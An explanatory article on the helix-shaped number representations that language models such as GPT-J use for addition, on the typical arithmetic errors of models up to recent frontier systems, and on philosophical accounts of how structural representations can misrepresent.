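# Misrepresentation and arithmetic errors in helix-based addition by language models

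## How do language models represent numbers as a helix?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of it. After training on large amounts of ordinary writing, many models can complete "37+25=" with "62", although nobody programmed them with rules of arithmetic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, have examined several of these models to find out how they add. Some represent a number as a point on several circles and a line at once, and add by combining two such points into a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) named this shape a generalized helix in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

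The same models still get sums wrong. When this happens, the helix code may have misrepresented a number, or the code may have been right and later parts of the network decoded it incorrectly. The circles may also never have represented exact numbers. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing where in the network the code is and how strong the evidence for it is.

### The parts of a transformer

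Most of the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in many models, whole small numbers. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, has a single token for each integer from 0 to 361, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has one for each integer up to 999. The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes the lists through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). Each layer adds to the values in the list at each position in the text, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream.

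Layers add to that total through attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. MLPs work on one position at a time, and each contains thousands of neurons. A neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

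Researchers often use two methods, probing and activation patching, to study the inside of a model. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to decode a quantity, such as the number 37, from a model's activations (the values its internal units take on a given input). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace an internal state with one from another run, or with an artificial one, and observe how the output changes.

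### The helix formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and found that the activations rise and fall regularly as the number grows, with strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A period here is the number of steps after which the pattern repeats. They also found a direction in the activations along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie in roughly a straight line. Their formula puts both findings together. It describes the state for a number a as C·B(a), where B(a) is a list of nine values:

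B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The first entry is the linear term. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on one circle. The researchers used linear regression to fit the matrix C, which maps these nine values into the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's residual stream.

For the number 37 the linear term is 37, and the circles work out as follows.

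| Period | Remainder of 37 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | −0.68 | 0.73 |

A step from 37 to 38 moves the point half a turn on the circle of period 2 and 36° on the circle of period 10, but only 3.6° on the circle of period 100. The circles with short periods therefore keep neighbouring numbers well apart. A step from 37 to 47 returns the point to the same position on the three circles with the shortest periods, so only the circle of period 100 and the line separate the two numbers. The numbers 37 and 137 have the same position on all four circles and differ only on the line. The formula does not determine whether a position on a circle stands for a digit, a remainder or one part of an exact value.

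Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. They picked 100 partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The peak at period 2 appears when they analyse 360 integers but not when they analyse 361, which they acknowledge as a limitation of the Fourier analysis. They kept both periods because their later intervention experiments on the model supported them.

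### Four steps from operands to answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the "Clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described in 2023 in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as hours do). In a blog post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni compares it to adding angles on a clock face. For a prompt such as "37+25=" the account runs:

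1. At the positions of the two operands, the residual stream comes to hold a helix-coded state for 37 and another for 25.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves both states to the last position of the prompt, the equals sign.
3. MLPs 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, build the helix-coded state for the sum, 62. This is the answer helix.
4. MLPs 19 to 27, again with a few heads, turn the answer helix into logits. This last stage is the readout.

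This division of labour is based on measurements of each component. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads recovers 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the operand helices, five pass the answer helix on to the logits, and four do some of both. MLPs matter more than heads, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of the total MLP effect. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the formula for the answer helix describes the outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later components. At layer 19, the fit starts to worsen and more of the output goes straight to the logits. The neurons' inputs also change at this point, varying mostly with the two operands in the earlier MLPs and mostly with the sum in the later ones.

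Step 3 is the least understood. Kantamneni and Tegmark hypothesize that the model applies a trigonometric identity, cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), to each circle separately. On the circle of period 10, for example, 37 sits at 252° and 25 at 180°. The identity gives (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, which is the cosine of 72°, the position of every number that ends in 2, including the answer, 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark know which MLPs the operand helices go into and that an answer helix comes out, but they could not isolate the computation in the model. Zhong and colleagues found that some small transformers do modular addition by a different procedure, the "Pizza" algorithm, so the presence of circles does not show which arithmetic the network performs on them.

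Later work has made some progress on this step in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced addition to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. The neurons fall into groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow to the plane of its group's circle, and the group's arrows sum to one that points at the angle of the answer. When the researchers set the 28 neurons to zero, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they silenced all the remaining neurons in that MLP, it fell only to 86%. Llama's MLPs multiply two internal quantities, the operation the identity needs, but Feucht and colleagues present their account of how the neurons use this multiplication as a hypothesis. Their result also does not necessarily apply to GPT-J, whose MLPs have no such multiplication.

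### How strong the evidence is

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Most of GPT-J's numerical mistakes were off by exactly ten.

The main test of the helix was a patching experiment. Suppose the researchers run the model on 37+25 and store its state at the token 37. They then run it on a prompt with a different first operand, say 81+25, replace the state at that operand with the stored one, and measure how much the logit for 62 rises. Averaged over 100 such pairs of prompts, the rise was 8.34 at the best layer, which serves as a ceiling. When they instead inserted the point that the helix formula gives for the original operand (37 in this example), the average rise was still 7.21.

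They compared this with three other summaries of the state, each with nine or a similar number of terms. Circles without the line gave 6.83, the first nine principal components (the directions along which the model's activations vary most) gave 6.13, and a polynomial in *a* gave 3.09. The comparison with principal components is the most informative because those directions are computed from the activations without any assumption about numbers. A formula that does better with the same number of terms has probably captured something the model uses.

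Some checks tested whether the helix did well only because its formula is flexible. The helix still outperformed the principal components when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched with the remaining 20%. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, patching with the helix had no effect. Deleting the helix's dimensions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole state at that layer. For the equals sign, the nine-term formula for the answer helix outperformed 27 principal components at some layers.

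To reduce noise, the patching experiments used only prompts that the model answers correctly. They therefore support the helix representation for correct additions, but they don't show what happens to the answer helix when the model gets a sum wrong.

The code also has a limited range. Along the leading principal component, GPT-J's states for the integers 0 to 360 break sharply at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer from this that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. They had already kept the operands below 100 so that every answer would be a single token in all three models, and they cite the break as another reason to study two-digit addition. A model such as Gemma 2 9B, which has a separate token for each digit, must need some further procedure to combine the digits.

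For Llama 3.1 8B, the helix describes the operands well but the answer less well than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's different MLPs let it use additional methods to add. Feucht and colleagues later found periods of 20 and 50 in the same model, which the original formula lacks and which may partly explain the poorer fit. Llama is also the best of the three models at addition, so the helix fitting it worst is a slight problem for the account.

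On some tasks other than addition, the helix is no longer the best summary of the state, even in GPT-J. The table shows how much each summary raises the logit of the right answer at the best layer.

| Task | Real state | Principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
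| a mod 2 (odd or even) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix falls behind on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and, narrowly, on the equation. GPT-J's states for numbers probably contain structure that the formula leaves out and that the model uses when a task requires it.

### How widespread the code is

Wave-like codes for numbers are common well beyond these three models. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe with built-in sines and cosines to recover each integer from 0 to 999 from its embedding in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Because a model has only one embedding for each number, they tested the probe on numbers left out of its training. It was nearly always right, and it scored zero in control tests on random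 vectors and shuffled embeddings. Earlier probes that assumed a straight line had done much worse.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the result from embeddings to the models' inner layers. They found the same dominant frequencies in the number embeddings of all the models they compared. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted to one layer usually worked on the others too, except the first and last.

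A spectral peak is weak evidence that a model has a usable code for numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including word embeddings that predate transformers and the bare frequencies of numbers in training text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same ten billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10. Yet a linear probe for a number's remainder after division by 10 scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and stayed at chance on the LSTM. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit were scattered so widely that the ten groups overlapped. Eight existing models, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, did score almost perfectly on the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10. The patching results for GPT-J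 are stronger evidence of a usable code than spectral peaks are.

The clearest exception is OLMo 2 32B. Kadlčík and colleagues found little regular wave pattern in its number embeddings, and their probe did poorly on them. But the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B and 1.12% for the smaller OLMo 2 7B, whose embeddings do follow the pattern. Accurate addition evidently does not require sinusoidal embeddings. OLMo 2 32B could still build circles in later layers, which the probe did not cover. In GPT-J, the helix fits much better after the first layer than before it. Štefánik and colleagues studied inner layers, but they left out models above 30 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware, so their work does not show whether OLMo 2 32B builds circles there.

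## What kinds of mistakes do language models make when they add?

Most of GPT-J's numerical mistakes are off by exactly ten. Much larger models also make patterned mistakes on much longer numbers. The table gives a worked example of each main kind of mistake.

| Kind of error | Sum | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-ten: differs from the sum by exactly ten | 31 + 25 | 56 | 46 |
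| Off-by-one: one digit is too high or too low by one | 347 + 285 | 632 | 532 |
| Close carry: a carry from a column that sums to 9 | 352 + 244 | 596 | 696 |
| Close carry: no carry from a column that sums to 10 | 352 + 254 | 606 | 506 |
| Misaligned operands: one number shifted before adding | 555555 + 123456 | 679011 | 5679006 |
| Magnitude: roughly the wrong size | 37 + 25 | 62 | 415 |

These kinds overlap. A close carry error is an off-by-one error in which the column to the right only just reaches, or only just misses, the total that produces a carry. A misaligned sum is usually the wrong size too; the one in the table is more than eight times too large. If a model answers 52 to 37+25, the answer is off by ten, but its tens digit is also one too low, as it would be if the model had missed the carry from 7+5. The answer 46 to 31+25 is also off by ten, but it can't come from a missed carry,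 because 1+5 doesn't produce one. The wrong answer alone is therefore often not enough to identify the cause.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often some of these errors occur. They gave each model 10,000 addition problems, made from 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They ignored commas and accepted a reply if any run of digits in it was the exact sum.

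Every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made some mistakes at 20 digits. However, models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short script to calculate the sum. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the script or from miscopying the result.

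The researchers sorted each wrong answer by the first of these tests that it passed:

1. It is a runaway error if it is at least 50% longer than the right answer.
2. It is a misalignment error if its first six digits match the sum that results from shifting one operand by up to ten places.
3. It is a close carry error if its first wrong digit, reading from the left, is too high by one next to a column that sums to 9, or too low by one next to a column that sums to 10. The column sum includes any carry coming in.

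The tests are applied from the left because the models write their answers in that order. The tests rarely conflict, since only 543 of the roughly 18,000 answers that passed the second or third test passed both.

| Model | Mistakes that fit misalignment or a close carry | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
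| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were mostly close carry errors, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misaligned operands. More than a third of GPT-5's mistakes were of neither kind.

Few of these matches are likely to be coincidences. Bie and colleagues put the chance that a random answer passes the misalignment test at about 0.002%. A random slip would pass the close-carry test about 2% of the time, because about a fifth of columns sum to 9 or 10 and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits the pattern. The percentages describe only the models' answers, because Bie and colleagues did not examine what happened inside the models.

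### Misalignment and three-digit tokens

A model receives a long number as several tokens, and many tokenizers cut it into groups of three digits starting from the left. For example, 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 becomes 352, 945 and 6. Their sum, 11831536, becomes 118, 315 and 36. The first token of each operand is a number of ten-thousands, but the first token of the sum is a number of hundred-thousands, so the model can't get the first token of the answer just by adding the first tokens of the operands.

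Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested how the grouping of digits into tokens affects addition, using the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and operands of seven to nine digits. Adding commas (8,302,080) forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right, so that tokens for the same place values line up. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well, so familiarity with commas in numbers is unlikely to explain the improvement.

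The grouping mattered most when the answer had more digits than either operand. On those sums, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right without separators. In nearly all the failures, its first three digits were correct and the fourth, which starts the second token of the answer, was wrong.

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix, also groups digits in threes from the left. According to *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module for that model, a token's place value therefore depends on the length of the whole number, which is harder to learn than a fixed rule.

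Bie and colleagues found traces of the same grouping in newer models. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also varied with a period of three, but those of the Gemini and Gemma models, which take digits one at a time, did not. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned the operands, they most often shifted them by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models most often shifted them by one.

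This evidence links tokens to misalignment but doesn't explain how they cause it. The two operands in this experiment always had the same length, so their tokens lined up, and it is unclear why a short token at the end would cause a shift. The models with single-digit tokens also tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that mixing tokens of different lengths weakens the benefit.

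Misalignment errors are hard to explain in terms of the helix code, because a model could represent the number in every token correctly and still add the wrong tokens together.

### Close carries as independent failures

Close carry errors usually change only a few digits of the answer. Bie and colleagues therefore proposed a simple model in which each close carry fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. A sum with n close carries is then correct with probability (1−p)ⁿ.

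Suppose p, the chance of an error at each close carry, is 2%. A sum of two 20-digit numbers has about four close carries, so the chance of a right answer is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. At 75 digits there are about 15 close carries, and the chance falls to 74%. At 100 digits there are about 20, and it falls to 67%. The model becomes less accurate on longer numbers even though it is equally reliable at every step.

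To test this, Bie and colleagues took the sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p for each model to match its error rate on them. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first failure. If failures are independent, the probability that the first one falls on the third close carry, for example, is (1−p)²p, or about 1.9% when p is 2%. The observed counts were often near the predicted ones, and nearest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry. The test looks at where in a sum failures occur, and it doesn't show that the same p would predict a model's accuracy at other lengths.

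The total number of carries seems to matter less. Singh and Strouse found no clear relation between it and GPT-3.5's accuracy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three checkpoints, or saved versions, from the later stages of training. They were most accurate (96.8% to 100%) on sums where a carry runs through every digit, and least accurate (65.6% to 73.8%) on sums whose digits suggest a long chain of carries but don't produce one. Some of the long-chain problems were less varied than the others, which may have made them easier.

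### Results on newer models

Newer models have since replaced those tested in *AI-rithmetic*. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested several of their successors on 31 October 2026, with 20 sums at each length and reasoning set to high so that the models could work through a sum before answering.

| Model | 10, 30 and 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
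| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 of 60 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The first three models made no mistakes at lengths where their predecessors often failed. Getting all 60 answers right is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. The two experiments differ in their prompts as well as their models, since Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer.

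Reasoning probably accounts for part of the improvement. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested Gemini 3 at two reasoning settings on number tasks that include addition. On the longer inputs, accuracy rose from 63.4% at the minimal setting to 85.0% at the high one, which used 21 times as many tokens. Smaller open models with less room to reason still become less accurate as the numbers get longer. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), accuracy fell as the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, even when the prompt gave the rule for adding column by column. One model got the new carry right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value.

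Mohsenvand did not sort the remaining errors by type. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 failures occurred because it ran out of its budget of 32,768 tokens, so they are weak evidence about how it adds. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete and had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single bad carry could explain one wrong digit, while a shifted or dropped group of digits is more likely to produce hundreds. It is still unclear whether close carries and misalignment cause most errors in these models.

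### Numbers in one token and numbers in many

The evidence for the helix comes from a much narrower setting than these long sums. The operands were below 100 and each answer was a single token, so the network had to produce all of "62" in one step.

Most studies of carrying use numbers that span many tokens. In *The Shape of Addition*, for example, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so to get each digit it needs the carry from columns it has not yet written. Wen and colleagues attribute its off-by-one errors to noise in a continuous internal estimate of that carry. Such an explanation may not apply to GPT-J, because in Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums it never has to pass a carry from one token to the next.

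GPT-3.5 is an intermediate case, because it handles three digits at a time. Singh and Strouse set aside the sums in which the answer was longer than the operands and had no separators, which left 81 mistakes. Of these, 77 were off by one, nearly all in the last digit of a token, which is the digit that a carry from the next token would change. Carries inside a token hardly ever went wrong, which suggests that the model adds within a token more reliably than it carries between tokens.

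A theory that fits one kind of arithmetic can also fail on another within the same model family. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) applied the noise account of Wen and colleagues to multiplication in Qwen3.5-2B, which also reads numbers digit by digit. On products of two-digit numbers, the account predicted the error rate less accurately than a constant.

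## How can a representation that works by structural correspondence be wrong?

If a model answers 52 to 37+25, the answer is wrong, but the model's helix code may not be. The code can misrepresent the sum only if it represents the sum at all. It seems to represent numbers by structural correspondence, since turns around its circles and steps along its line match steps from one number to the next. Philosophers disagree about how a representation of this kind can be wrong. Their answers affect what researchers would have to find inside a model before blaming the code for a wrong sum.

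### Vehicles, contents and targets

A vehicle is a physical or computational state that represents something, such as the ink on a paper map or a pattern of activation in GPT-J. Its content is what it represents as true, for example that the sum is 52. Its target is the thing it is supposed to be about on that occasion, here the actual sum of 37 and 25. A vehicle misrepresents when its content does not fit its target.

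On a town map, the dots for the station, the library and the castle are vehicles. If the station's dot is closer to the library's than to the castle's, the station itself is closer to the library. Philosophers call this kind of match a structural correspondence. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A structural correspondence exists when some function f pairs each vehicle with a thing so that, for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂:

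V(v₁, v₂) holds exactly when H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds

V, a relation among the vehicles, and H, a relation among the things represented, can be of different kinds. For example, on the helix code's circle of period 10, V could be "lies 36° further round" and H "has a last digit one higher", with 0 following 9.

Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, argues that shared structure matters because it lets people draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning about its representation. A walker can measure two routes on a map instead of walking both. If GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm, it does something similar by combining angles instead of the numbers themselves.

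### The objection from misrepresentation

Suppose that structural correspondence is all there is to this kind of representation. The objection then runs as follows:

1. A vehicle represents a thing if, and only if, it structurally corresponds to that thing.
2. If the vehicle does correspond to the thing, it represents the thing correctly, because correctness for a map or model consists in having the right structure.
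3. If the vehicle does not correspond to the thing, then by the first premise it does not represent that thing at all.
4. A vehicle therefore never represents a thing incorrectly.

If a printer swaps the castle and the library on a map of Oxford, the relations among the dots no longer match the relations among the buildings. According to the first premise, the sheet is then an accurate map of any town that has the two buildings the other way round, and it is not a bad map of Oxford because it doesn't represent Oxford at all. Similarly, a helix state at the position for 52 would be a correct representation of 52, whatever numbers the model was adding.

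This is a serious problem because many philosophers think that only things that can misrepresent are representations. In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin gives the example of the sea, whose level indicates the moon's position. He argues that the sea doesn't represent the moon because its level can't misrepresent the moon's position. If the objection is sound, the helix code doesn't represent numbers either.

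The first premise is also weak because correspondences are very easy to find. Shea (2013) points out in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that any two sets with the same number of members can be paired one to one, usually in many ways. For any operation on the first set, some operation on the second, however strange, will match it. Ten positions on a circle can pair with the ten digits in 3,628,800 ways. Specifying which relations must match helps, but doesn't always leave only one pairing. If adding angles must match adding last digits, four pairings still qualify, with the digit d at 36d°, 108d°, 252d° or 324d°. The position at 252° could then stand for 7, 9, 1 or 3.

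### Homomorphism with a separate target

Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, replies by giving up the first premise while keeping structure central to the theory. He defines structural representation using homomorphisms, which are mappings that carry relations over from one structure to another. A homomorphism can map several elements to the same image, as when 37 and 47 share a position on the circle of period 10.

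For Bartels, a homomorphism explains only a vehicle's potential representation, or content. A separate "representational mechanism", which may be an intention or a causal process, determines its target. The printer's sheet has Oxford as its target because someone made it as a map of Oxford, but its content is a town with a different layout. The sheet can misrepresent Oxford because content and target are independent and can therefore differ.

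Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, make two criticisms of this defence. The first is that the representational mechanism separates representation from misrepresentation and from non-representation independently of homomorphism or any other structural condition.

Their second criticism is formal. Bartels weakens the definition of homomorphism so that inaccurate representations can satisfy it, but Pero and Suárez argue that the weakened relation no longer preserves structure. They also test the stricter mappings against three kinds of inaccurate scientific representation, which they call abstraction, pretence and simulation, and each mapping fails to accommodate at least one of them.

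The first criticism seems too strong for the helix code. A mechanism may determine that the answer helix is about the sum of 37 and 25, but not which number the helix represents that sum as being. That must depend partly on the state's position on the circles and the line. The second criticism is harder to avoid. Real maps and activations never match their targets perfectly, so a theory that requires an exact mapping will exclude most of them.

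### Forced and unforced errors

Robert Cummins also separates content from target, and he uses the distinction to classify errors. In the chapter *More about Error*, Cummins (1996) says that an error occurs when the representation a system applies to a target does not represent that target. He calls the error forced if the system's scheme of representation contains no correct representation of the target, and unforced if it contains one but the system selects another.

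One of his examples of an inadequate scheme is a language with a finite number of expressions, which cannot represent all the facts of arithmetic. A single circle with ten positions is a smaller example, and whether it is adequate depends on what it is supposed to represent. If the target is the exact sum of 37 and 25, error is forced, because no position on the circle distinguishes 62 from 52. If the target is only the last digit of the sum, the scheme is adequate. The correct position is then 72°, which stands for 2, and landing at 108° would be an unforced error.

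Cummins distinguishes what a scheme can represent from a system's ability to use it. Galileo represented the distance a body travels as the area of a geometrical figure. When acceleration varied, the figure had a curved side. Its area still represented the right distance, but the geometry of the day had no method for comparing that area with others. Similarly, a neural network could have a correct state for the sum that its later layers can't use.

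He also distinguishes a representation's accuracy from its effectiveness. Accuracy comes in degrees, and a large inaccuracy may do no harm. Treating mass as weight is a mistake, but it does no harm when a process only has to find the heavier of two nearby objects. For this reason he rejects theories on which a representation's content depends on how a system uses it. These theories take the content to be whatever the representation is applied to when it is used correctly, and he thinks they undermine the notion of error.

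However, if use plays no part in determining content, as this position holds, it is hard to see what would make one of the four pairings of positions with digits the correct one. Most later structural theories do give use a role.

### Consumers and their history

Ruth Millikan's theory, which she first set out in 1984, gives the main role to the consumer, the part of a system that uses a representation. In the best-known example, a returning honeybee dances in a way that varies with the distance and direction of nectar, and the bees watching are the consumers. In a simplified code that Shea uses to explain the theory, the distance in metres is 300 divided by the number of waggles, so three waggles correspond to 100 metres.

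According to Millikan, the history that explains why the dance exists settles this rule. In the past, bees that saw three waggles flew 100 metres, which helped them survive and reproduce when there was nectar at that distance. The dance's proper function, in Millikan's term, is to guide bees to nectar. If a bee now dances three waggles when the nectar is 150 metres away, its dance is false, because the rule still assigns 100 metres to three waggles.

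Shea argues that the structural correspondence doesn't independently determine content in this theory. If the watching bees had always flown 60 metres after three waggles, and had found nectar there, then three waggles would have meant 60 metres. The theory would allow a code in which the distances followed no simple rule. The correspondence results from what the consumers did and doesn't explain why the dances have their contents.

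In a language model, the readout is a natural candidate for the consumer, and training takes the place of evolution. On this view, the position at 252° stands for 7 because the readout was turning that position into answers ending in 7 when training reinforced correct sums. This rules out the three other pairings of positions with digits.

On this theory, a state's content depends on the history of its successful use, so a readout can misread the state on a particular occasion. Misreading would be impossible if the content were whatever answer the readout now produces from the state, because the answer would always match the content.

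### Exploited correspondences

Shea thinks that structural correspondence plays a larger role in some systems than in the bee dance. The watching bees respond to each dance separately, so a scrambled code would work just as well for them if it were equally reliable. A map reader who measures several routes and takes the shortest relies on the relations among the points, so the method would fail if the points were scrambled. Shea calls a correspondence "exploited" when a system relies on it in this way.

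Nicholas Shea developed the idea of exploited structural correspondence in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, builds on the book by dividing exploitation into two requirements. The first is causal sensitivity, which requires that relations among the vehicles affect later processing. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something in the environment, but they fail this requirement because nothing in the brain responds to them. The second is success relevance, which requires that the system's success at its task depend on how well the vehicles' relations match the relations in the world. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

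A system's task functions determine what counts as success. Shea derives these functions from processes that made the system's behaviour persist: natural selection, the survival of the individual, and learning from feedback. A frog snaps at small black flying things, and this behaviour has persisted because many of them were food, so catching one that isn't food is a failure.

These requirements give an answer to the objection from misrepresentation. The task and its history select one of the many available correspondences, and that correspondence assigns a content to each vehicle. On a given occasion, the system may be in a state whose content doesn't fit the target. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, give the example of a rat that has learned one maze and has to navigate another. The target of its internal map is the new maze, but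 the content is still the old one. The map is accurate to the extent that the two mazes overlap.

The correspondence can also be approximate. Shea notes that a map is still useful if one of its points is slightly out of place, and Lee and Calder add that the match only needs to be as close as the task requires. A state that is 8° off on the circle of period 10 is still closest to the correct digit, but the same error on the circle of period 100 moves it by about two numbers, which can make it misleading.

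This weakens Pero and Suárez's second criticism of Bartels, because exploitation doesn't require a strict mapping. But without that requirement, it's somewhat vague how poor a match can become before there is no correspondence left to exploit.

### Whether exploiting structure is enough

Artiga questions whether exploiting a structural correspondence is what makes something a representation. His argument depends on how strictly one defines "exploiting".

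On a loose definition, a structural correspondence counts as a representation if it helps explain how the system succeeds by using its individual states. For example, some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. The on and off states of such a cell correspond to the presence and absence of a bat's call, which helps the cricket escape. But the cell is only a detector, like the sensor in a thermostat, and most defenders of structural representation want to exclude detectors. Facchin argues that some detectors satisfy even a demanding definition.

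Artiga then considers stricter definitions, which add requirements one at a time:

- The system uses relations among its states, and not only the states one by one.
- Some component responds to those relations.
- The system performs varied mathematical operations on the states.
- The system can use the states offline, when the thing represented is absent.

These conditions exclude simple detectors. However, Artiga suspects that the remaining cases look like clear representations because of the added conditions, not because they use structure. Detectors also use structure, in the loose sense. He also doubts that the added conditions regularly occur together, as they should if they identified a single scientific kind.

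Lee and Calder discuss several replies to such objections. The most plausible is that detectors and structural representations differ in degree. A rat's internal map has a much richer structure than a single cell, and a graded concept can be useful even if it has borderline cases. Accepting this reply means conceding part of Artiga's point, because the distinction then depends largely on richness of structure.

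The criticism matters less for the question about wrong sums. Artiga states that he is not discussing theories of content, and he accepts that structural correspondences help to explain why systems succeed. Explaining error requires fixing which number a state stands for, and exploitation can contribute to this even if it is not the mark of representation in general. The helix code is also a favourable case by Artiga's stricter standards. If the Clock account is right, which is still a hypothesis for GPT-J, the network performs arithmetic on the states, and its success depends on the relations among their angles.

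### What a language model's task is

Language models raise a further difficulty for this theory. Many of them have only received and produced text, so it is unclear whether they have any task that involves the world beyond text. Williams examines whether structural correspondences could still give the models' states contents about that world.

He argues that the answer depends partly on training. In pre-training, the learning algorithm rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text, so the model's task is to predict probable text. Many chatbots are then trained further on human judgements of their answers. If the judges penalise false answers because they are false, the model acquires the task of giving true ones.

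Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would get the capital wrong but would succeed at predicting probable text, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

GPT-J was only pre-trained, so its task is to predict text. By that standard, 52 is a mistake after "37+25=" because the correct answer to a sum is much more common in text than any particular wrong one. The standards of arithmetic and text prediction agree on easy sums but could disagree on a sum that people often get wrong, where a pre-trained model that reproduced the common mistake would be succeeding at its task.

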